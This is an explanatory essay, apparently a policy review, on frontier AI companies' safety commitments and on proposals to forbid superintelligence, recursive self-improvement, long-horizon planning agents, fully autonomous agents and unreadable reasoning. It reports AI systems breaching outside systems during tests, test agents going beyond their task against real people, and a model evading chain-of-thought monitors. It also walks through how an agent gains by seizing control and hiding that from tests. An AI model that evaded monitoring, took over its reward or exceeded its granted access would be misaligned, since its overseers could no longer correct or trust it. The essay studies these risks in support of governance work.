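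People who follow these policies closely disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader discusses an earlier essay that explained such commitments in general terms and said developers would delay a model if they needed more time to make it safe. The reader concedes that the essay didn't explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where other developers don't delay. Other commenters point out that the essay discussed escape clauses and the expectation that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation. Both readings have some basis in the text, so a promise of this kind needs to state what happens when a competitor refuses to stop.

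The three companies' provisions for rivals also affect one another. Anthropic's policy requires it to be at least as careful as other developers if they are all careful and can prove it, but if one developer races ahead, all three companies have grounds for doing less. This resembles Katja Grace's game in which each player does best by copying the other, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has promised to go first. The provisions are unlikely to start a pause, but they could help sustain one if companies could check on one another.

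### Anthropic meets its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for automated research in its revised policy, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner found the statement in a filing for the company's stock market launch.

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automated research is plausibly responsible for much of that increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at twice that rate would bring an 81-fold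 gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic relied on the second route and on its expectations of future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but there were earlier signs that the company was close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR, using Anthropic's private figures, put the acceleration in progress at a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

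Anthropic had narrowed the definition a week before METR's mid-July cut-off date. Under the July revision, the company would not count the threshold as met if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace was constant or slowing. Anthropic said that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had been hard to apply. There is a good case for the change, because a constant pace does not indicate a runaway process. But the change also means a company could automate most of its research without reaching its own limit, if progress from other sources slowed at the same time.

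When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of whether its models have dangerous tendencies. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report on such a model. Meeting the threshold does not itself oblige Anthropic to halt. Whether it must delay development depends on its two commitments about competitors, and with several companies near the frontier, it may never have clear enough evidence to trigger either.

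Outsiders can't easily check the determination. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts for future models because it said they could help other developers go faster, and Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it expects to cause the acceleration or when. Anthropic reported this determination even though it had a commercial interest in appearing to be below a safety limit, but a company that wanted to conceal a breach could withhold the same kind of information.

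At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause doesn't apply to development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive rejects a pause in development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal limits on its speed. The decision to pause releases is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost that its policy doesn't require. It is also easier to reverse than a pledge, since the pause was Anthropic's own choice and the company can end it.

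### Commitments in China

Chinese developers have signed some of the same promises, though fewer of them have said when they would stop development. Zhipu was an original signatory of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and MiniMax and 01.AI were among the companies that had joined by February 2025. All three have formally committed not to develop a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

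In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on the safety of advanced AI. These commitments overlap with what Western companies had promised, but set no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

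A more detailed proposal came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025, a red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching it. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If it is between the lines, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

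Tests often cannot establish exactly how close a model is to a threshold, a problem that troubled Anthropic in February 2026. Acting at the yellow line gives a developer some margin for error, and Google DeepMind's early-warning tests serve a similar purpose. But a developer that suspends only deployment can keep a model that has crossed a red line.

When the two organisations applied the framework to recent models in 2025, they found none beyond a red line. Most of the models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for self-replication or strategic deception. No model had crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Those results are more than a year old and are weak evidence about today's models. The framework is guidance that other developers are free to ignore, so although it shows how a Chinese red line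 might work, it doesn't show what Chinese companies have promised.

### Two agreements in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a series of incidents in which AI models gained access to outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump had adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, not just AI that far exceeds human abilities, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it.

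Under the accord, developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
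- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's controls start during training, so they apply earlier than a rule about release would. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways, which limits the models' behaviour rather than their abilities. The accord sets no capability threshold and gives the auditors no stated power to halt development.

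The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Independent audits and board oversight could make companies more likely to notice when a model crosses one of their own thresholds, but they do not determine what the companies must do next.

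Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Others can still join.

The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons, growing autonomy and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public collection, which could include testing methods as well as results. This would make it easier to compare companies that now define and measure their thresholds differently. The call treats loss of control as a risk to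 reduce, but sets no level at which a developer would have to stop.

Neither agreement names a type of system that companies may not build. The Paris Call comes closer to allowing for such a ban, because its signatories commit to complying strictly, at every stage of a model's life, with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. If a government prohibited a type of system, the companies would already have agreed to obey, but they would have to obey such a law anyway, and the call does not commit any of the six governments to passing one.

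## Should superintelligence and self-improving AI be off limits?

Unlike the two autumn agreements, one of the most widely signed appeals about AI specifies something to forbid, which is building superintelligence before scientists agree it would be safe. In 2026 the organisation behind the appeal also began pressing for a narrower limit, on AI that does the research used to build the next AI.

### A ban that only agreement could lift

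The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

When the institute launched the statement in October 2025, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI.

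Under the statement, the ban would stay in force while experts disagree, so nobody could build superintelligence if half of all AI scientists thought it would be safe and half did not. Normally, a government has to show that a product is dangerous before banning it, so companies can go on making it while experts disagree. Medicines are already treated somewhat as the statement proposes, since a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe before selling it. Russell makes a similar point in the announcement, describing the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because the public could refuse a system that every expert considered safe.

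Both conditions are vague, because the statement does not specify how large a majority makes a consensus, who counts as a scientist, or which countries' publics have to agree. The scientists would also have to agree about a system that nobody has built, so they would need either a theory that guarantees safety or great confidence in what they had learned from weaker systems. If they never get either, the prohibition becomes permanent.

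### The argument for prohibition

Two writers and a campaigner have made the fullest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Andrea Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, had set out the reasoning at greater length in June. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

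1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Developers cannot choose or check the goals of such a system, so its goals would probably differ from ours.
3. A superintelligence with different goals could overpower humanity, and would have reason to.
4. Nobody will find a reliable way to control it in time, and nobody could correct a failed first attempt.
5. This would happen whoever built it, so a careful company or country gains nothing by being first.
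6. Governments can still detect and stop attempts to build it.
7. What people would lose by waiting is worth less than the danger they would avoid.

If all seven are true, governments should together forbid anyone to build it.

Premise 2 rests on how engineers make AI. They reward a model for good outputs instead of writing its goals line by line, and training keeps whatever internal machinery produces those outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar carries energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. An AI system trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something that only resembles helpfulness. Developers could not easily predict this. Miotti cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models.

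Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might switch the system off, so premise 3 can hold even if the system hates no one. Premise 4 makes the problem unusually hard. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here they can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and their method has to work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so.

A common reply is that premise 4 is false. Developers might learn to control each generation of AI with help from the one before, so that no single step is very large. Today's models usually do what people ask, which is some evidence for this view, though the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face is evidence against it. Both are weak evidence about superintelligence, because no model so far could overpower humanity if it tried. Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim to AI built with something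 like current methods and understanding. Their prediction would not apply after a breakthrough in control, so their argument supports a ban that could one day be lifted.

### What would people lose by waiting?

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects superintelligence to bring new drugs, treatments fitted to a patient's own biology, a tutor for everyone and faster progress in every science. He and Priscilla Chan started a project to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects that to happen much sooner. On this view premise 7 is false, because people would die of diseases that AI could have cured.

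The strength of this objection depends on the size of the danger, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all deaths from the day it arrived, which is far more than Zuckerberg promises. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of everyone alive. To save as many lives in expectation as it lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7 points. Someone who puts the whole danger at 5% should therefore refuse to wait ten years, while someone who puts it at 50% should be willing to wait much longer, provided that researchers use the time to reduce the danger. Counting future generations too favours waiting.

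Supporters of the ban also dispute how much people would lose. Several signatories quoted by Hardin want AI tools for medicine, energy and education, and think these tools can deliver the benefits without superintelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, partly supports them. An Anthropic mathematician obtained it in November 2026 with Claude, which does not outperform people at everything. The community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it as correct. But Claude is a general-purpose model, so a ban would have to allow very capable general models, or people would lose results like this one.

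Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors have proposed a middle course between a ban and a race. They want society to take "maybe a decade or so" over a transition that they otherwise expect to take about a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People would still get the benefits, but later.

### Would someone worse build it first?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that a Western ban would give China a monopoly, while North Korea, terrorists and criminals worked in secret. Zuckerberg has a milder version of this worry. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. The objection contradicts premise 6 by assuming that governments could not stop everyone.

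Miotti answers that building superintelligence takes a large and visible industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Countries in the agreement could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

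This argument works well for criminals and terrorists, who could hardly hide a data centre of that size. It works less well for China, which would have to join the agreement or face enforcement by countries with much to lose from a confrontation. Miotti concedes that Washington has little interest in cooperation. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that even the British government, a likely ally, has said a ban is not the right approach. Miotti also expects better algorithms and chips to reduce the resources required until monitoring fails, perhaps within a few years. To keep working, a ban would then have to cover smaller computers and perhaps research itself.

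The fear of a less careful rival also depends on premise 5 being false. If nobody can control superintelligence, losing the race to a reckless developer is no worse than winning it. Racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a careful developer has a much better chance of keeping control than a reckless one. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about whether control is possible.

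Zuckerberg also opposes central restrictions because, according to Axios, he worries more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. His essay proposes giving everyone a superintelligence so that no person or institution can dominate. Centralisation would be a serious concern if a ban exempted governments. But his proposal would balance power among people only if each system obeyed its owner, which premises 2 and 4 deny. Meta's own AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

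### Is there a point at which AI becomes superintelligent?

Another objection is that premise 1 treats superintelligence as one definite thing, when AI may surpass people at different tasks in different years. The definitions in use give this some support. The statement's introduction refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement changes this to "most". A model that beat everyone at two-thirds of tasks would meet the announcement's definition but not the introduction's. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that surpasses the collective intelligence of humanity.

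ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence by its power instead, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Whether a system meets this definition depends on its situation as well as its abilities. For example, a highly capable model on an isolated computer might not qualify until someone connected it to the internet.

Supporters of a ban can accept much of this. Yudkowsky argued in TIME in 2023 that the key thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without knowing it, which he saw as a reason to stop well before reaching them. But the earlier the limit is set, the more useful AI it forbids, and the statement gives no guidance on where to set it. This is one reason some campaigners have turned to a process that people can observe now.

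### Halting self-improvement instead

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's policy director asked countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have made it safe. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) credits the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. The proposal is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, because companies could keep selling their models and improving them through human-led research. But it would take effect sooner, because it restricts work companies are already doing.

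The fear is that each AI system will build the next one faster. Suppose an AI system takes a year to build its successor, the successor takes six months to build the next, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so any number of them fits within two years, and people have less and less time to check each new system. If every round instead takes as long as the last, progress stays steady. The danger therefore depends on whether AI shortens the rounds and whether something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps them long.

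The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

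The doubling is a rough figure. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

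There are reasons to expect a smaller speedup. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half would take as long as before. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant says that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. For the pace to keep doubling, AI would have to get better at choosing ideas and interpreting results. Wang expects that it will. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that models will clearly be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", and that the remaining obstacles are specialised know-how, plumbing and experimentation.

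### What could a rule on self-improvement forbid?

A rule could forbid full automation, in which AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and build the next model with no person involved. This would still allow ordinary programming tools, but it might take effect too late. In May, METR (2026) objected that the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. People were still doing much of the work at that point, which supports the objection. A company could also comply with the rule by keeping a few researchers on the payroll with little to do.

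A rule requiring a person to approve every training run would apply earlier. But researchers test ideas on many small models before they train a large one, so the rule would have to specify which runs count. If it covered small runs, it would restrict software that nobody fears, such as a spam filter that retrains itself each night or a program that tries hundreds of settings for a small model and keeps the best. If it covered only large runs, an AI agent could develop a new training method on small models unsupervised, and a person would approve only the large run that used it.

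A speed limit would restrict how fast models improve, whoever does the research. One possible unit is the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which Cotra explains is measured against the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. But a legal limit would need a more exact measurement than METR could make. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. If the legal limit had been two, the company and an inspector could have disagreed, using the same figures, about whether it had broken the law. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements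 are not getting easier. A speed limit would also penalise a major discovery made by humans, while allowing a fully automated laboratory that progressed at a normal pace.

Computing power is easier to measure than progress. Zuckerberg has called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote the "vast majority" of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. A government could turn this idea into law by capping the share used for automated research, though he was not proposing a law himself. A fixed percentage would allow more computing power for self-improvement as companies grew. If a company kept its share at 20% while its total computing power grew fivefold, it would use as much for self-improvement as it once had for everything.

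Lawmakers could instead ban systems based on what they can do. A bill before the US Congress would outlaw any system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use, because its sponsors say today's models can automate such research. The objection is sound if courts read the wording literally. A coding assistant that repairs a bank's payment system can also write code for training a new model, and it has that capacity whichever job it is given. A ban on automating AI research, rather than on the capacity to do so, would let the bank keep using the assistant. But inspectors would have to look inside AI companies to enforce that ban, whereas they could test for a capacity from outside.

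### What do the companies want to build?

The leading companies disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly to approach it, but they are still working towards it or towards systems that could help produce it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the company as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company". Miotti notes that Altman has also repeatedly warned that superhuman AI is the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Giella reports that in 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would help outsiders see what OpenAI is building but would not stop the company from building it.

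Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in November 2025 that the company would pursue a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets conditions for the internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, rather than ruling out building them.

Anthropic agrees with the campaigners more on speed than on prohibition. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and called on the industry to slow down. But he rejects a pause in development, and the legal speed limits he proposes would let companies keep working towards more powerful systems.

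Meta's leaders differ in tone. Zuckerberg wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone and is surprised that other developers talk so much about doom. On 22 November, Wang warned that humanity could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and criticised the industry for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable, but he did not ask for a ban. He cited Zuckerberg's appeal on computing power and Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months as evidence that companies can choose a different path, according to Lichtenberg.

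## Which designs have been proposed for the forbidden list?

Some researchers would forbid certain AI designs even in systems that are far from superintelligent. They have proposed ruling out agents that plan far ahead, agents that no person controls, models whose reasoning nobody can read, and systems that are conscious or appear to be.

### Agents that plan far ahead

In April 2024, a month after the meeting in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Stuart Russell and two other researchers proposed banning developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. Such an agent chooses between plans according to how well it expects each one to serve a goal over a long period. Their paper, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), also proposes mandatory reporting and strict government control of the resources needed to make these agents.

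Their argument begins with an agent that tries to maximize a reward that people can withhold. Suppose, for example, that the agent can earn one point a day for 1,000 days, and its supervisors withhold the point on one day in ten because they dislike what it did. If it accepts their judgement, it earns 900 points. If it seizes control of the points, it earns 1,000, but if it tries and fails, its supervisors switch it off and it earns nothing. Trying therefore has the higher expected reward once the chance of success exceeds 90%.

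A weak agent earns more points by obeying, but a capable one may earn more by taking over and then making sure nobody can take the points back or switch it off. An agent that counted only today's point would gain much less from taking over, so the proposal concentrates on long-term planning. As in the argument about superintelligence, the incentive does not depend on the agent's goal, so the reasoning also applies to planning agents that pursue something other than reward.

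Tests are a poor safeguard against such an agent. The weak agent in the example passes because a takeover would probably fail. A capable agent also passes if it recognises the test, because it would lose points by misbehaving. Testers could only learn what it would do with a real chance of taking over by giving it one, which would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents, and that developers should not build such agents.

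The argument may not describe the models that companies train. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, which could leave a model with useful habits and no long-term goal. This objection is reasonable while most tasks are short, but it becomes weaker as developers train agents on longer projects, where success depends on planning. Lawmakers would also have to decide how far ahead an agent may plan and how capable it may be. Many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as running a research project, would probably be close to any limits they set.

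Developers are moving towards the design that the proposal would forbid. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that companies increasingly deploy agents on long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. None of the company policies described above rules out long-term planning. Bengio has since begun work on AI that has no goals of its own.

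### Agents that nobody controls

Four researchers at Hugging Face proposed a different limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a fully autonomous agent, the highest of its five levels of autonomy, as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
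|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to enter into it | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

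A shop's customer service software could be built at any of these levels. A simple processor summarises a complaint for an employee. A router sends the complaint to the billing or delivery department, and a model with tools can look up the order. A multi-step agent keeps working until it has resolved the problem, but it can use only the tools the shop gave it. A fully autonomous agent could write its own code to issue refunds, even if the shop never gave it a way to do so.

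Mitchell and colleagues examined how giving AI agents more control affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and found that the risks to people grow. Because errors accumulate, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. An outsider could also hijack an agent and have it send out confidential information. Autonomy has benefits too, such as helping a blind person on a busy staircase, so rising risk does not by itself justify a ban. The case for banning the highest level of autonomy is specifically that an agent free to write and run any code could override the people in charge of it.

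The definition is hard to apply to the agents now on sale. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), today's systems can use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents. An ordinary coding agent is already fully autonomous according to the table, but not according to the written definition if it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its code can reach. A ban based on the table would outlaw some of the most widely used AI products, while one based on the written definition might allow almost any agent whose developer had set some limits.

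Whether an agent writes code is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. An agent that writes programs on a sealed computer is probably safer than one that writes none but can make payments from a company's bank account. In 2026, agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability, with internet access, went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. The incident supports the claim that giving up control is risky, but AISI responded by restricting what the agents could access, and most testing has resumed.

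### Models whose reasoning nobody can read

Developers can keep some control over a capable agent by reading what it writes while it works. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. A second AI system, the monitor, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, explains why the text a model writes while reasoning is informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a stack of layers. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through text that the model has written and then reads back. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model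 has to write part of it down, and it mostly does so in ordinary language because it learned from human writing.

Developers could lose this advantage in several ways. If they reward only correct answers, the text may drift from readable English. If they reward reasoning that looks harmless, the text may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. They could also adopt a design that does long calculations internally. Researchers call such unwritten reasoning "neuralese".

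Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They did not ask for a ban, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could get in the way of better safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similarly mild advice in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends designs that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods give as much insight. That condition is seldom met, because an unreadable design may be cheaper.

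In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that part of OpenAI's new model was a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Studies have found that looping can save 50% to 90% of the computing power, but the extra passes produce no text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

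Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of steps a model must compute one after another before it writes a token. Raschka, who writes about the engineering of language models, adds that looping does not suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work between tokens. This is a serious problem for a ban on looping, because the ban would forbid a model that runs through its 32 layers twice but allow a 64-layer model that is about as deep.

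It is less clear whether a factor of two is small. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers let a model solve problems twice as long without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow problems about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and according to the post, loops probably add less than new layers do. However, a developer may be able to add more loops after training. One small research model ran with 64 loops after training with at most 32. The largest looped model in the published research uses only two, so very deep looping may not be practical.

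A rule could limit depth itself, whether it comes from loops or layers. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the safety research group Redwood Research, asks companies to report how many steps of reasoning their most capable models can take without readable text, and to let outsiders verify the figures. The request covers internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an unreadable design more cheaply at that stage. Redwood does not propose a limit. One definition discussed in the forum post would allow up to 100,000 unwritten steps. GPT-3 takes about 400 steps to produce a token, so a model as deep as GPT-3 could loop about 250 times under that definition. Geoffrey Irving of AISI argues that a limit has to be very low to mean much.

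Others would let companies choose any design that passes a test. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests that companies use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could read the chain of thought or examine the model's internal workings. A critic in the same discussion replies that the test would come too late, when the company has already spent heavily on the model and has a strong incentive to interpret the results generously. The critic adds that the test covers only misbehaviour that people already know to look for. The first contributor thinks it is easier to get a design dropped once there is evidence against it. The critic's point about timing is persuasive, but the two rules are compatible, and the critic suggests adopting both.

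Written reasoning is already becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December article, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without writing down any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and in simulations they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI did not measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

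Looping may have contributed to Astra's result. But Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to new designs, and if he is right, a ban on particular designs would only slow the decline in monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra could evade monitors of its reasoning when told to try, although it broke safety restrictions less often overall than an earlier model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports, however, that training models to write more informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, though the gains may not survive further training. Companies still monitor chains of thought, but no binding rule requires them to build models for which this works.

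### Systems that may be conscious, or seem so

The proposals so far are meant to protect people, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger also wants to protect AI systems from suffering. In 2021 he called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Nobody knows what makes a physical system conscious, so developers could unknowingly create one that suffers and then copy it millions of times.

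The moratorium is almost impossible to apply if taken strictly. It could halt much of AI research if "knowingly risks" covers every system that some respectable theory allows to be conscious. If the phrase covers only systems that scientists agree are conscious, the moratorium may never apply, since some philosophers think no digital computer can be conscious.

Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed a more permissive approach in 2025. Under their principles, research should prioritise understanding AI consciousness and preventing suffering. An organisation could develop a conscious system only if this would contribute significantly to those aims and it had effective ways to minimise suffering. It would also have to proceed in stages and avoid overconfident claims. This approach has an advantage over a moratorium because scientists could learn to recognise consciousness before someone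 creates it by accident, but each organisation would largely judge its own work.

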